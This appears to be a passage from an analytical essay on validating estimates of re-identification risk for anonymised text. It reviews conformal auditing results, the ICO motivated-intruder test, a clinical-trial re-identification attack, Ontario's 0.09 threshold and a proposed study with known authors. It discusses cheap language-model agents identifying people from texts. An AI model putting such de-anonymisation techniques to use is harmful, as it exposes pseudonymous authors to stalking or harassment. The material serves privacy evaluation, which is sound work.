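| Direct | Metadata about each case | 5.2% | 92.9% | 1,268 |
| Direct | Keywords from each case | 97.3% | 97.3% | 1 |
| Direct | Text of each case | 99.4% | 99.4% | 1 |
| Direct | Keywords, plus clues from a language model | 71.5% | 97.0% | 20 |
| More protected | Metadata about each case | 0.3% | 93.2% | 1,268 |
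| More protected | Keywords from each case | 87.2% | 95.3% | 4 |
| More protected | Text of each case | 96.4% | 96.4% | 1 |
| More protected | Keywords, plus clues from a language model | 61.5% | 94.5% | 27 |

For the direct release, the median candidate list shrank from the whole pool to a single case when the attacker had keywords instead of metadata. The documents were the same, so a risk estimate is hard to interpret unless it states what the attacker knows.

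However, the keyword attack is easier than most real attacks. Its profiles apparently came from the same cases as the released documents, so the program only had to match each document with its own keywords. An attacker who knows someone from work or social media has different information.

The list also gets longer as the auditor asks for higher coverage. For the more protected release and the keyword attacker, the median list had 1 case at 90% coverage, 4 at 95% and 19 at 99%. The size of the matching population doesn't depend on the coverage chosen, so the length of the list is not an estimate of it.

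### Biographies, descriptions and blogs

Huang and colleagues ran similar tests on three other kinds of text, again with a target of 95%.

| Texts | Attacker | First guess right | Coverage | Median list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 1,000 candidates | Searches with the text | 36.2% | 95.6% | 264 |
| | Adds clues from Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% | 95.0% | 189 |
| | Adds clues from Qwen3 8B | 38.0% | 95.8% | 265 |
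| Descriptions of famous people, about 400 candidates | Searches with the text | 47% | 99% | 120 |
| | Adds clues from Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 96% | 90 |
| Descriptions of fictional people, about 400 candidates | Searches with the text | 50% | 97% | 169.5 |
| | Adds clues from Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 97% | 171 |
| Blog posts | Has 1 other post per author | 8.7% | 94.6% | 222 |
| | Has 3 other posts per author | 14.3% | 95.6% | 210 |
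| | Has 10 other posts per author | 20.9% | 94.6% | 176 |

Clues from the language model Llama shortened the lists for biographies and famous people, but Qwen's made no difference to the biographies. For the court cases, adding clues to the keyword attack lengthened the median list from 1 candidate to 20, perhaps because the program then gave less weight to the words that best identified a case.

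The improvement for biographies is also uncertain. According to the paper's list of set-ups, the searches with clues considered only the 200 most similar candidates out of 1,000, which would shorten the lists whether or not the clues helped. But the lists made with Qwen's clues had a median length of 265, which is above that limit, so it's unclear which searches the limit applied to.

Huang and colleagues also tried clues from GPT-5 on descriptions of fictional and lesser-known people. All the figures they report are identical to those without clues. Either the clues changed nothing or the program never used them, so this test doesn't show whether stronger models make the attack more dangerous.

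The descriptions come from *Textwash* (Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes, 2022), in which 401 people each described a famous person, a lesser-known person and a fictional one. Each category had only ten people, with about 40 descriptions of each. The roughly 400 "candidates" are therefore descriptions rather than separate people, and a list of 120 could cover all ten famous people or as few as three. The test mostly measures whether a program can match an anonymised description to its original.

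Kleinberg and colleagues also asked volunteers to name the people in the anonymised descriptions. The volunteers identified 18% of the famous people, 2% of the lesser-known ones and 1% of the fictional ones. Nobody could find the fictional people on the web, but the word-matching program found the right entry for half of them because its pool contained the original descriptions.

In the blog tests, the lists shrank as the attacker obtained more posts by each author. However, a median of 222 is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the size of the pool. The threshold in that test was 0.948, so the lists probably contained nearly every author in the pool. Elsewhere the paper gives a median of 7 for an attacker with ten posts per author, without explaining why this differs from the median of 176. The blog results are therefore evidence that extra posts help an attacker, but weaker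 evidence of how much they help.

### When the attacker or the release changes

The guarantee applies only to the declared attacker and to texts like the calibration texts. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when a threshold set for one situation is used in another. After they calibrated on a blog attacker with ten posts per author, coverage was 94% for that attacker but 83.5% for an attacker with one post per author. For the court cases, coverage fell from 96.5% to 92.3% when they moved from the direct release to the more protected one.

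Both tests made the attack harder. The true author ranked lower than before, so lists based on the old threshold were too short. An auditor using them would have overestimated how far the attacker could narrow the pool.

The opposite change is more dangerous for the author. If an auditor calibrates on a weak attacker and a stronger one later appears, the stronger attacker will rank the author higher, so lists made with the old threshold would contain the author more than 95% of the time. Checking coverage would not reveal a problem, but the lists would be far longer than the new attacker needs.

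*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows how to reduce the loss of coverage from gradual change by giving more weight to some calibration data, such as the most recent. This would help if people's writing changed slowly, but it wouldn't help much when a new model can suddenly identify many more authors, as happened within two months in the tests on Reddit comments.

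### An average over many texts

Coverage of 95% is an average over authors, so some authors can have a lower chance of being on the list for their text. If 90% of a forum's users are always on their lists and the other 10% are on them half the time, the overall coverage is still 95%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients but wrong for every patient under 25.

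They also explain that there is no easy remedy, because no useful method can guarantee coverage for each individual without further assumptions about the data. Even guaranteeing 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population requires predictions about as wide as those for 99.5% overall coverage. In the court cases, raising coverage from 95% to just 99% lengthened the median list from 4 candidates to 19.

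An auditor can calibrate separately for a few groups chosen in advance, such as new and long-standing users, but each group then needs its own calibration texts.

List length could still be useful if it separated risky texts from safe ones, but in several of the tests it barely did. For the direct release of the court cases, the lists from the keyword attacker with clues had a median length of 20 and an average of 20.1, and one divided by the length averaged 0.0499, so nearly every list must have had about 20 candidates.

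A likely reason is that the candidates' probabilities are nearly equal. With the paper's usual settings, a profile that matches the text perfectly gets at most about seven times the probability of one that shares no words with it. Among 1,000 candidates, even the best match then has a probability below 1%, although the program's first guess for the biographies was right 36% of the time. When probabilities are this close, a candidate's score depends almost entirely on its rank, so every list includes roughly the same number of top-ranked candidates.

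### Authors outside the pool

A list can't contain an author who isn't in the candidate pool. If a share ρ of authors is missing from the pool and the lists cover 95% of the others, overall coverage is (1 − ρ) × 95%. With 30% of authors missing, it is 66.5%.

Huang and colleagues measured this on descriptions of fictional people, keeping only the most similar candidates for each. With 50 candidates, the pool lacked the right one for 16% of texts, and coverage was 84%. With 100, those figures were 8% and 92%. With 200, the pool always contained the right candidate, and coverage was 97%.

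*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a "joker" to some lists to stand for anyone who hasn't appeared in the data before. The simplest test for whether a list needs one is based on how many people appear exactly once. If 300 of 1,000 earlier texts came from authors with only one text each, the chance that the next author is new is about 30%.

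Adding a "somebody else" entry to the list restores the guarantee, but an auditor learns little from a list of four people plus "somebody else". On a large public website, where most authors might appear only once in any sample, nearly every list would need that entry.

### One divided by the length

Huang and colleagues warn that one divided by the length of the list is not a probability of re-identification, although it resembles the 1/k rule for a random guess among k matching people. In their results, when the keyword attacker used clues on the direct release of the court cases, one divided by the length was about 5%, but the attacker's first guess was right 71.5% of the time. For biographies without clues, the figures were 0.5% and 36.2%.

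The gap arises because the length of the lists depends on the hardest texts. Suppose an attacker ranks the author first for 72 of 100 texts, between second and 20th for another 25, and lower for the other three. The lists need 20 candidates to reach 97% coverage, even though the attacker usually needs only one guess. Llama's clues for fictional people raised the share of correct first guesses from 50% to 60%, but the median list didn't get shorter.

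The figure can also be too high. If an attacker's first guess is right half the time, each list needs only one candidate for 50% coverage, and dividing one by the list size gives 100%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that an organisation could withhold or edit documents whose candidate lists are shorter than a set minimum. With a minimum of ten, it would have published nearly all the court cases with lists of 20, although the attacker could link most of them on the first guess. The organisation would have detected this risk if it had set a limit on how often the attacker's first guess could be right.

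The guarantee limits only how often the list omits the author. A list of the whole pool always includes an author who is in the pool, even if a better attacker could easily identify them. A long list is therefore weak evidence that a text is safe.

### What someone about to post would need

Someone drafting a post can't easily produce such a list. She would need at least 19 texts, and preferably hundreds, by known authors in circumstances like hers. She would also need a candidate pool that includes her, and enough information about everyone in it to run the attack. Anyone with all this could also re-identify many other people.

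A website could do it for her, since it knows which account each post came from and could build profiles from older posts, much as in the blog tests. But its lists would cover only its own accounts, so they wouldn't measure the risk from a colleague who remembers the author's accident or an attacker who searches the open web.

The website would also have to calibrate on posts like the drafts people submit. People are more likely to check a post about an illness or an employer than one about a football match, so a random sample of past posts would not be exchangeable with those drafts. The stated 95% would also not apply to a draft that the author chose from several because it had the longest candidate list.

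## How an estimate could be validated

Conformal auditing lets the auditor check its claim by counting how often the lists contain the known author. The other methods also have tests, but the tests check different things.

| Study | What it estimates | Input | Ground truth | Threat model | Calibration or ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Eight personal attributes | A Reddit user's comments | Labels by human readers | Someone who reads the comments | Neither, only accuracy |
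| Cruz and colleagues | Chance of an income over $50,000 | Ten census facts | The person's survey answer | None | Both |
| Rocher and colleagues (2019) | Chance that a person is unique | Census and survey records | A count of the whole population | Someone who knows a person's details and finds one matching record | Ranking, and calibration in part |
| Krčo and colleagues | Share of cleaned texts that still identify someone | Synthetic texts | The facts put into the text, with a census model | A language model that guesses the facts | Neither |
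| Zheng and colleagues | Matching population (k) | One post or conversation | Annotators' own count | Someone who knows all the disclosed facts | Ranking and size of error |
| Lermen and colleagues | Whether two accounts share an owner | Posts from both accounts | Users' own links, or one account split in two | An attacker with a fixed pool of accounts | Ranking of matches, after the search |
| Wen and Li | The name behind a text | One synthetic interview | The real person it describes | A model with or without web search | Accuracy by confidence label, after the attack |
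| Desai and colleagues | The author's name | One text | Known authors | A model without web search | Both, mostly after the attack |
| Huang and colleagues | A list that contains the author | One text and a profile of each candidate | Known authors | A declared attacker with a fixed pool | Neither, only coverage |

Cruz and colleagues ran the most complete test of calibration, but their models forecast income. Desai and colleagues came closest to testing a forecast of re-identification. They compared a model's familiarity ratings with its success at naming authors, but the ratings were not probabilities, and the model gave them without reading the text.

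Zheng and colleagues imagine BRANCH working like a password strength meter, which a developer can test by trying to crack the passwords it has rated. A researcher could test a model's risk estimates in the same way, by having it rate posts, trying to identify the people who wrote them, and comparing the results. None of the studies in the table did this, and no other published study seems to have either.

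### The motivated intruder test

Organisations that release data sometimes ask others to try to re-identify the people in it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls this the motivated intruder test. Under the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, an organisation must consider every practical step that someone determined to identify a person would be reasonably likely to take.

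The imagined intruder is reasonably competent and can use the internet, libraries and public documents. They may also question people with relevant knowledge, or advertise for them to come forward. The ICO's examples include journalists, estranged partners, stalkers and researchers who want to expose weak anonymisation. An organisation can run the test itself or hire outsiders, who may know of sources its own staff have overlooked.

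The ICO lists nine obvious sources for an intruder, including generative AI chatbots, church records, genealogy websites and press archives. Krčo and colleagues describe this as a specific requirement to consider the risk from language models, which is a little stronger than the ICO's wording. The list includes chatbots as a source for an intruder to consult, whereas the agents that searched for the scientists in Anthropic's interviews did most of the intruder's work themselves.

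Other parts of the guidance do cover such agents. An organisation must consider how much time and money identification would require, and should take a method more seriously as it becomes cheaper. It would be hard for an organisation to argue that nobody is likely to use an agent that costs less than 50 cents per interview. The guidance is under review because of a data law passed in June 2025, so the details may change.

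The ICO counts a guess as identification only if the guesser has "a degree of certainty" that the information is about one person and not another. By this standard, a stranger who picks one of Eastmere's five matching nurses at random has not identified the post's author, even if the guess is right. A test of risk estimates should therefore record how confident the attacker was, as well as whether the name was correct.

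### An attack on a clinical trial report

The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada publish the trial reports that drug companies submit for approval, after the companies anonymize them. Both regulators set the highest acceptable probability of re-identification at 0.09. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, tested whether a report that met this limit would withstand a re-identification attack.

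The report described a trial of an eye drop for people with diabetes who were having cataract surgery. The company Privacy Analytics used software to find dates, medical histories and other identifying details. It estimated the risk from the number of patients who shared the same details, and allowed for details the software had missed. It then deleted details or made them vaguer until the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval was at most 0.09.

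A separate firm, Good Research, tried to identify the 500 patients who lived in the United States. Its analysts considered using death records, social media, hospital discharge records, voter lists and freedom of information requests, and recruiting the same patients again. They found six suspected matches, four through death records and two through posts on Facebook and Reddit. On a five-point confidence scale, four matches scored 1 (under 20% confidence) and two scored 2 (20 to 39%). The attack took 145 hours, or about 24 hours per suspected match.

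Nobody checked the six names, because the drug company didn't know who its patients were and would have had to ask the individual clinics years after the trial. Branson and colleagues instead collected figures from earlier attacks in which someone had checked the results.

| Data attacked | Suspected matches checked | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions, using a marketing database | 20 | 2 (10%) |
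| UK Labour Force Survey, using the web | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| UK Labour Force Survey, using commercial data | 50 | 14 (28%) |
| UK Living Costs and Food Survey | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| The same survey with more precise locations | 42 | 18 (43%) |
| Washington State hospital records, using news reports | 35 | 8 (23%) |

Together, 50 of the 217 suspected matches (23%) were correct. At that rate, one or two of the six eye patients would be correctly matched, about 0.3% of the 500. The true number is probably lower, because the earlier teams may have checked only their most confident matches. Even if all six matches were correct, the attacker's success rate would be 1.2%, and very probably below 3% after allowing for chance.

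The 9% limit therefore held against this attacker. But the result doesn't show that the estimate was calibrated, because estimates of 5% and 50% would also have passed the test. The whole report also had only one limit, so the attack could not show whether the method distinguishes high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

The patients were also fairly hard to re-identify, since diabetes and cataracts are common. A trial for a rare disease might give a different result, the researchers caution. Branson and colleagues were not entirely independent, since they worked at Privacy Analytics, Good Research and Novartis, whose subsidiary had sponsored the trial.

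The attack would probably take much less effort today. Li's agent took about 16 minutes for each match that Li accepted. Scientists who describe their own publications are far easier targets than the eye patients, but an agent can also search obituaries and social media.

Unconfirmed re-identifications are a common problem in this field. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* lists fourteen attacks on health and other data. In one, researchers reported re-identifying 75% of 11,000 people without confirming any. The review also counts the AOL case as one person re-identified out of 657,000. That fraction would be a poor estimate of the risk to AOL's users, because the reporters needed to identify only one person for their story.

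### Attacks by a program

A program can attack many more documents than a team of people can. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment on collections that included 400 German hospital letters and 58,636 e-mails from the energy company Enron. The researchers used detection software to find names and other identifiers and replaced them with invented ones. A program then tried to link documents written by or about the same person.

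Before the names in the e-mails were replaced, the program ranked the right person first in 72% of its searches. Afterwards, the result depended on how many of the names the software had found.

| How the detectors were combined | Share of names found | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Any one detector is enough | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| At least two must agree | 83.1% | 5.1% |
| All must agree | 4.4% | 25.5% |

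Ranking the three releases by the share of names found gave the same order as ranking them by how well the attack worked. A developer could use this share as a simple forecast, but it applies to a whole collection and doesn't measure the risk to the writer of a single e-mail.

Maier also reports a failed prediction. The researchers expected better name detection to make linking harder but help a second attack, which tried to recover names from how often their replacements appeared. The second attack recovered no identities, however many names the software had found. This failure is informative because the researchers had a definite prediction to compare with the results, and a test of risk estimates also needs a definite prediction.

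### Limits of 9% and five people

An organisation that uses risk estimates must also decide how much risk is acceptable. The Ontario privacy commissioner's *De-identification Guidelines for Structured Data* (2016) set limits of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 for releases that would invade people's privacy to a low, medium or high degree. The edition that replaced it in October 2025 sets limits of 0.09 where re-identification would have a low impact on privacy and 0.05 where the impact would be high, according to BLG's *De-identification of personal information and the new IPC Ontario guidelines* (2025). Huang and colleagues cite the 0.09 limit but misdate it to 2016. The guidelines are not binding, as Carters' *Ontario IPC Releases Updated De-Identification Guidelines to Strengthen Responsible Data Use* (2025) points out.

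The limit applies to two probabilities multiplied together:

overall risk = chance that someone attacks × chance that the attack succeeds

Suppose everyone in a file has the same details as four others in it, so an attack on any one person succeeds 20% of the time. If the organisation publishes the file, Ontario's guidelines treat an attack as certain, so the overall risk is 20% and the file fails. If the organisation instead shares it under contract with a partner that has moderate safeguards and moderate motives, the guidelines put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. If that is the most likely kind of attack, the overall risk is 6%, which is acceptable for low-impact data but not for high-impact data.

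In *Nouveau guide officiel ontarien sur l'anonymisation des renseignements personnels*, Palisson (2026) rejects the assumption that someone will attack every public file. He compares the vaccination records of olive pickers in Provence in the late 1950s with a file on terminal cancer among heads of state. People would be much keener to re-identify the heads of state, but Ontario's formula assigns both files an attack probability of 1.

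Palisson is right that this isn't a realistic forecast, but it is a sensible rule for an organisation that can't recall a file once people have copied it. For the author of a post, the chance of an attack could be almost zero or almost one, depending on whether a former partner is looking for her. An experiment can measure how often attacks succeed, but not how likely anyone is to attempt one against a particular author.

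The other common limit is a group of five. Krčo and colleagues trace it partly to the NHS's *Anonymisation Standard for Publishing Health and Social Care Data* (2013). Under a similar rule for published tables of counts, an organisation shows a number only if it covers at least five people. IPC Ontario describes that rule as a loosely defined technique.

By the 1/k rule, a person in a group of five has a 20% risk of being re-identified, and meeting a 9% limit takes a group of about 11. The nurse from Eastmere, who is one of five, would therefore meet a 20% limit but not a 9% one.

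Ontario wrote its limits for tables with one row per person. The organisation can decide which columns an outsider might know about. A post has no columns, so anyone applying these limits to it must first work out what it discloses. An estimate of k that is four times too high, a typical size of error for BRANCH, would make a group of 3 look like a group of 12 and clear both limits.

### A study with known authors

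The missing study would need authors whose identities are known, and their consent. It could work as follows:

1. A custodian recruits authors, confirms who they are and collects one post from each. The authors must have written the posts before they heard of the study.
2. The researchers declare the attackers, including the tools, time and background information that each one has.
3. The risk estimator reads each post and states a probability of success for each attacker. The custodian locks these figures away before any attack begins.
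4. The attackers, who can't see the estimates, either name one person for each post and state their confidence, or abstain.
5. The custodian compares the names with the sealed list and releases only the totals.

Branson and colleagues used some of these safeguards. One team anonymized the report and another attacked it, and the attackers did not pass the suspected names back to the drug company. A custodian who knows who wrote the posts could check every suspected name, which would remove the main weakness of that attack.

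The study needs several attackers because a post can be safe from one but not from another. One could be a stranger with a current model and the open web. Another could have a list of candidates, such as everyone who works at the author's hospital. For some posts, the list should leave the author out, so the study also measures how often the attacker names someone who didn't write the post.

Acquaintances should take part too, with the author's permission. Branson and colleagues cite a test on UK census tables in which people were right 36% of the time when they thought they had found a neighbour, and 61% of the time when they thought they had found themselves or a relative.

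A separate calculation gives a rough estimate of how often acquaintances would see a post. IPC Ontario suggests assuming a person has about 150 friends. If all 150 of the nurse's friends live in Eastmere and 1,000 random residents read her post, about three of the readers will know her (1,000 × 150/48,000).

The researchers would also need to convert an estimate of k to a probability, because 1/k is not the chance of success for any of these attackers. They could use half of the posts to measure how often each attacker succeeds at different values of k, base the conversion on those rates, and test the resulting probabilities on the other half.

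### How many posts it would take

The researchers would sort the posts into bands by predicted risk and count the successful re-identifications in each. Chance has a large effect on the counts when the risk is low. Suppose the estimator rates 1,000 posts at 1%, and an attacker identifies who wrote ten of them. The observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the true rate were 0.5%, about 3% of such studies would still produce ten or more successes, and if it were 1.8%, about 3% would produce ten or fewer.

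The table gives similar 95% ranges for other bands, assuming each time that the estimator turns out to be exactly right.

| Predicted risk | Posts | Authors named | True rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.6% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 3% to 8% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |

The precision of the check depends mainly on the number of successful re-identifications. A hundred posts are enough to check a prediction of 50% fairly well, but 1,000 posts are too few to check a prediction of 0.1% well. At a risk of 0.1%, it takes about 10,000 posts to get ten successes, which means 10,000 volunteers if each person contributes one post.

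A band with no successes can also mislead. If the attacker's true success rate is p, the chance of failing on all of n posts is (1 − p)^n. For 300 posts and a true rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A study in which the attacker named none of 300 authors would therefore be compatible with a risk of about 1% per post. Among a million posts with that risk, the attacker could name about 10,000 authors.

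The same formula shows that a regulator's limit is much easier to check than a low prediction. Thirty-two failures in a row are enough to make a true rate of 9% implausible, and 59 are enough for 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures, and 0.1% takes almost 3,000.

Large errors are easier to detect than small ones, even when the risk is low. Estimator B, from the invented reliability table in the first part, put the risk at 0.1% for each of 600 posts, and the attacker named six of the authors. If B's estimates were right, we would expect 0.6 successes, and six or more would occur in about one in 25,000 such studies.

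These figures assume that the posts are independent, so each author should contribute only one. An attacker who recognises someone from one post will often recognise her from another. Suppose 100 authors contribute ten posts each, and the correlation between the results for two posts by the same author is 0.5. The standard correction divides the number of posts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 posts carry about as much information as 180 independent ones.

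With five bands and four attackers, there would be 20 comparisons. Even if the estimator were perfectly calibrated, about one of the 20 results would fall outside its 95% range by chance, so the researchers should decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

Running one automated attacker on all 2,700 posts in the table would cost at most $1,350, based on Li's cost of up to 50 cents per attempt. Analysts working at the pace of the eye-drop study, about 17 minutes per patient, would need roughly 780 hours. Most of the money would probably go toward finding enough volunteers and checking their identities.

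### Where such a study could mislead

People who volunteer for a re-identification study may be less careful than people who are afraid of being identified, and may use their real names more often elsewhere. The attackers would then succeed more often than they would against most pseudonymous users. Volunteers might also hold back their most revealing posts, which would make the attackers succeed less often. The researchers could ask for posts from accounts that people keep secret, and report results separately for people who have published a lot and people who have published little.

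A count of the people who match a post avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing who wrote the post. The annotators in the BRANCH study could therefore make such a count for any Reddit post. The problem returns when researchers use volunteers to convert the count, k, into a probability of being named.

A post may also have been in the model's training data, together with the author's username. Naming the author would then show only that the model had memorized the post. The study should therefore use unpublished drafts or posts newer than the training data. Removing authors with a long public history, however, would make the test unrealistically easy for the estimator, because a real attacker's model will have been trained on their older posts too.

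Counting the people who fit a post avoids this form of contamination, because the number is the same whether or not a model has memorised the post. For the same reason, the count does not capture the danger to an author whose writing a model has learned well.

An estimator that reads one post at a time would miss the risk from facts spread over many posts, and so would a study that gives the attacker one post at a time. In Eastmere, for example, 400 residents are 34-year-old women and about 480 are nurses. One post that reveals the author's age and sex and another that reveals her job would each seem fairly safe, but only 20 residents fit both descriptions.

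The study could repeat each attack with one post, ten posts and the whole account. A count could in principle also cover the whole account, but the estimator would then have to handle many more facts and might have to decide whether a detail from five years ago is still true.

Attackers also improve after a study ends. Maier reports that a program that could learn from examples ranked the right Enron employee first 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for one with fixed rules. Huang and colleagues say that auditors must recalibrate after any change to the attacker, even a new prompt or a new snapshot of the web. According to BLG, Ontario's commissioner says risk assessments are typically two or three years apart. That is much too long for attacks that use language models, which can improve sharply within two months.

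The custodian could keep the posts secret and attack them again with each new model, but the authors would keep writing, and other people would publish things about them. The ICO gives the example of a public body that released yearly statistics about a programme for three years, then refused the same request in the fourth because the risk had grown. The programme had become smaller, a high-profile event had made people curious about its participants, and the press had published more about them.

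Counting the people who match a post partly avoids the problem that attackers keep improving, because a new model doesn't change how many 34-year-old nurses live in Eastmere. But a new model may infer facts that an older one missed, such as a home city from a remark about traffic, and each such inference reduces the true k.

A failed attack does not prove that a post is safe. One attacker may fail because of a refusal, a small budget or a poor search, and another may succeed. A study should therefore record a refusal as a missing result rather than a failure, and report which attacker produced each success rate.

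A count of matching people doesn't depend on any attack, so a post that fits three people is still flagged as risky even after ten attackers have failed to name the author. But a high count can create false confidence, just as failed attacks can, and it would do so for the author of the C++ post.
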